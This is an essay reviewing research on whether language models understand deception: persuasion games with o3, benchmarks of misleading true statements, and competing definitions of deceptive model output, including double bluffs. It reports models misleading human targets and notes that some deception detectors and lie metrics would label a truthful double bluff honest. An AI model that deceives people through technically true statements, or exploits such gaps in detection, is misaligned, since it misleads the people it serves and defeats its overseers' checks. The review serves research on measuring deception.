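When persuaders could see what the target knew and valued, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded in 65 per cent of games and people in 22 per cent. When persuaders had to find this out by asking, o3 succeeded in only 6 per cent, no better than a player disclosing facts at random, while people succeeded in 29 per cent. In those games o3 asked fewer questions than people did and disclosed an average of 5.3 facts, compared with 2.5 for people.

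Happé's story resembles the easier version because it states what the captors know and expect. A model's explanation of the prisoner's answer doesn't show whether the model, in his position, would find out how much his captors distrusted him before answering. However, Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed for other reasons, such as weak planning over several steps or trouble with a partner who volunteered no information.

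When people played the target, o3 succeeded in 51 per cent of the games in which the persuader had to ask for information, and human persuaders succeeded in 34 per cent. Human targets may respond to rhetoric or offer information unprompted, so a persuader can win without a careful model of the target's beliefs. A model that misleads people may therefore understand less about how it does so than its success suggests.

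Few studies seem to have asked models to judge whether a true statement is deceptive. *CogToM*'s item about Mr Zhao's losses comes close, but its question is only about his motive.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that when models explained their decisions about whether a text was deceptive, they tended to treat factual accuracy as a sign of honesty and paid less attention to the writer's intent. When they wrongly classified a deceptive text as truthful, they often cited its honest tone, emotion or consistency. This is the mistake one would expect from a model that considers motive only when a statement is false. But these texts have no narrator to reveal the writer's beliefs, so a model that fails on them might still judge the prisoner correctly.

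Misleading public messages present a similar difficulty. In *RCMN* (2026), models given only a claim and its context could often work out the message's purpose and how readers were likely to interpret it. They were much less reliable at identifying how the message misled, particularly when it did so by leaving something out.

True statements can also mislead the models themselves. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that each of six models answered correctly unaided and added a statement that was true but didn't apply to the question. On average, the models switched to the wrong answer the statement suggested on 29 per cent of the items, compared with 75 per cent when the statement was false. OLMo-2-13B raised the 29 per cent average by switching on 73 per cent of the items, while the other five models ranged from 16 to 26 per cent.

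OLMo-2-13B still gave the suggested answer 62 per cent of the time on items where it had separately judged that the statement didn't apply. Recognising that a true statement is irrelevant evidently doesn't always stop a model from being misled by it. Likewise, someone who falls for a trick may be able to explain it well afterwards.

An example from *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) could serve as a direct test. Bob asks where Jim is, and Alice replies that she saw him in the cafeteria. This is true, but she also saw him leave, and she expects Bob to infer that he is still there. In a second version, Jim would leave without Alice seeing him. She would give the same answer and Bob would infer the same thing, but she would be honest.

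A model that judges by literal truth would call Alice honest in both versions, while one that judges by the effect on Bob would call her deceptive in both. In a third version, where Bob distrusts Alice and Jim really is in the cafeteria, her answer would be a double bluff.

The question should be whether Alice is trying to deceive Bob, not whether she is lying, because people disagree about whether a misleading hint is a lie. In an experiment with 222 English speakers, Wiegmann (2023) found that participants were more likely to call such hints lies when the story spelled out the hint and the intention to deceive.

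### What researchers count as deception

The definition in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* covers both Alice and the prisoner. It resembles the traditional definition but also counts unsuccessful attempts. Researchers who study deception by language models often use narrower definitions, some of which exclude the double bluff.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define deception by its effect, as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. They distinguish three mechanisms, which are fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", in which a technically true statement misleads through its framing, emphasis or implications. Their definition covers a double bluff that works, at least if the speaker bluffs systematically, but the three mechanisms don't describe it well. The prisoner invents nothing, leaves out nothing his captors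 asked for, and says nothing that would mislead someone who believed him.

Shi and colleagues also classified 50 benchmarks of deceptive output. All 50 test fabrication, nine test omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion, though none makes it the main subject. They attribute this gap partly to the difficulty of testing pragmatic distortion, since a researcher has to judge what a hearer would infer. They warn that pragmatically distorted statements also get past simple fact-checking.

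Some definitions of deception exclude the double bluff once researchers adapt them to models. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) starts from a psychological definition that includes attempts to conceal or fabricate information or manipulate it "in any other way", but its version for models keeps only concealing and fabricating. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* requires the output to convey the opposite of a known truth and to serve the model's instructions if a credulous receiver acts on it. The prisoner's double bluff meets neither condition, because his statement is true and a captor who believed it would find the tanks.

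In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) built five situations in which a model can gain by deceiving. One is the card game Bluff, in which a player puts cards face down and announces their rank. The researchers labeled a play deceptive if the announcement didn't match the cards, and honest if it did.

Under the usual rules of Bluff, an opponent who challenges an honest play must pick up the pile. A player with a reputation for bluffing can therefore announce two queens, play two queens, and hope for a challenge. This is a double bluff, but Merrill and Srivastava's rule labels it honest.

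Applied to an ordinary lie, Alice's original answer and the prisoner's answer, the definitions give these results.

| Definition | Lie | Alice | Prisoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Shi and colleagues | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive, if it works |
| *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, for models | Deceptive | Deceptive, because she conceals that Jim left | Probably not |
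| *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* | Deceptive | Unclear | Not deceptive |
| Merrill and Srivastava, in Bluff | Deceptive | Does not arise | Not deceptive |

A computer can apply Merrill and Srivastava's rule to huge numbers of plays without guessing at anyone's motives. They use different rules elsewhere. A car seller who conceals or plays down a known defect counts as deceptive, even without saying anything false. A guide in a maze counts as deceptive for recommending any move that isn't on a shortest route, so an honest mistake gets the same label as a trick.

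The researchers use these labels to train predictors to detect when a model's reasoning turns towards deception. If some of the "honest" plays in Bluff include a plan to provoke a challenge, a predictor would learn to treat that plan as honest. Asking the model after each play whether it was meant to provoke a challenge would give a rough idea of how often this happens.

The same problem affects measures of lying. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) gives a model an explicit or implicit reason to lie and defines its probability of lying as one minus its probability of telling the truth. A model that deceived a distrustful user by telling the truth would get a low score. The score would be correct under the traditional definition of lying, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model was honest.

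Adding a category for misleading truths doesn't necessarily help. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) asks a model judge to look for paltering, which it defines as technically true statements that intentionally omit key context. Alice's answer fits that definition, but the prisoner's doesn't. Under the rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a correct answer normally counts as not deceptive, but a separate and clear attempt to mislead can override this. A rater who could read the prisoner's plan might therefore mark his answer as deceptive.

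Another approach is to measure how far a conversation moves the hearer's beliefs from the truth. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports that such a measure matches human judgements of deception better than four earlier ones. The measure could detect a double bluff if it accounted for the hearer's distrust. But by itself it couldn't distinguish the Alice who saw Jim leave from the Alice who didn't.

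### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Even if a model explained the prisoner's answer, gave the right reply to both burglars and judged Alice correctly in every version, researchers would still disagree about whether it understood deception. Hu and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement about theory of mind in models to researchers using two different standards, one that a model match people's answers and another that it match the computation behind them. Most positive findings concern the answers, while most negative findings come from altered tests meant to reveal the computation, so both can be correct.

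Hu and colleagues favour the second standard. They imagine a program that stores each multiplication problem it gets wrong together with the right answer. Its scores keep rising, but it never learns to multiply. Researchers can't list every situation that calls for theory of mind, just as they can't list every multiplication problem, so matching answers give little assurance about the next case. A model that works from what people want and believe could handle unlisted cases. If it understood why the prisoner tells distrustful captors the truth, it would also answer that he should lie to trusting ones.

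On this view, tests should vary the situation but keep the principle. Hu and colleagues cite AGENT as an example, a benchmark in which a model can learn from scenes where someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit. The test scenes show someone going through a hole in a barrier.

The best argument for judging models by their answers is that nobody has established which computation people use. Hu and colleagues mention that people may apply a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine what they would do themselves, or link visible behaviour directly to mental states. If different people use different methods, or one person uses several, "the way people do it" isn't a clear standard for a model to meet. People also recall some multiplication answers from memory, which doesn't mean they can't multiply. We credit other people with understanding because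 of what they say and do, without inspecting how they arrived at it. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compares models with people on the same basis.

Sohail and colleagues tried to infer how people and GPT-5 chose their moves by fitting mathematical models of different strategies to each player's choices, but choices alone don't settle how GPT-5 played. In the inspection game, the same second-order strategy fitted both people and GPT-5 best. But a simulation of GPT-5 using that strategy changed its choice in 43 per cent of rounds, while GPT-5 itself did so in 53 per cent. In rock-paper-scissors, different strategies fitted people and GPT-5 best, although before a penalty for complexity, the strategy that best fitted people accounted for GPT-5's moves about as well as GPT-5's own best-fitting strategy.

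Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 failed when it had to ask about the target's mind because it relies on associations between what people say and what they do, whereas people also use a causal model of how beliefs and values produce choices. This explanation fits the results, but so do the limits on planning that Moore and colleagues acknowledge.

Stored answers are a convincing explanation for a high score on one published story, but they become less convincing as the tests become more varied. A stored explanation of the prisoner's answer won't help a model work out what to say to a trusting burglar. A model that kept succeeding on unfamiliar cases would have some general method, even if it wasn't the human one.

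Such a model might simply estimate how likely the hearer is to believe each possible statement and choose the one most likely to send the hearer to the wrong place. It would meet the first standard for understanding double bluffs, but whether it met the second would depend on whether people do something similar. A person who reasoned this way about the captors would probably get full marks on Happé's test.
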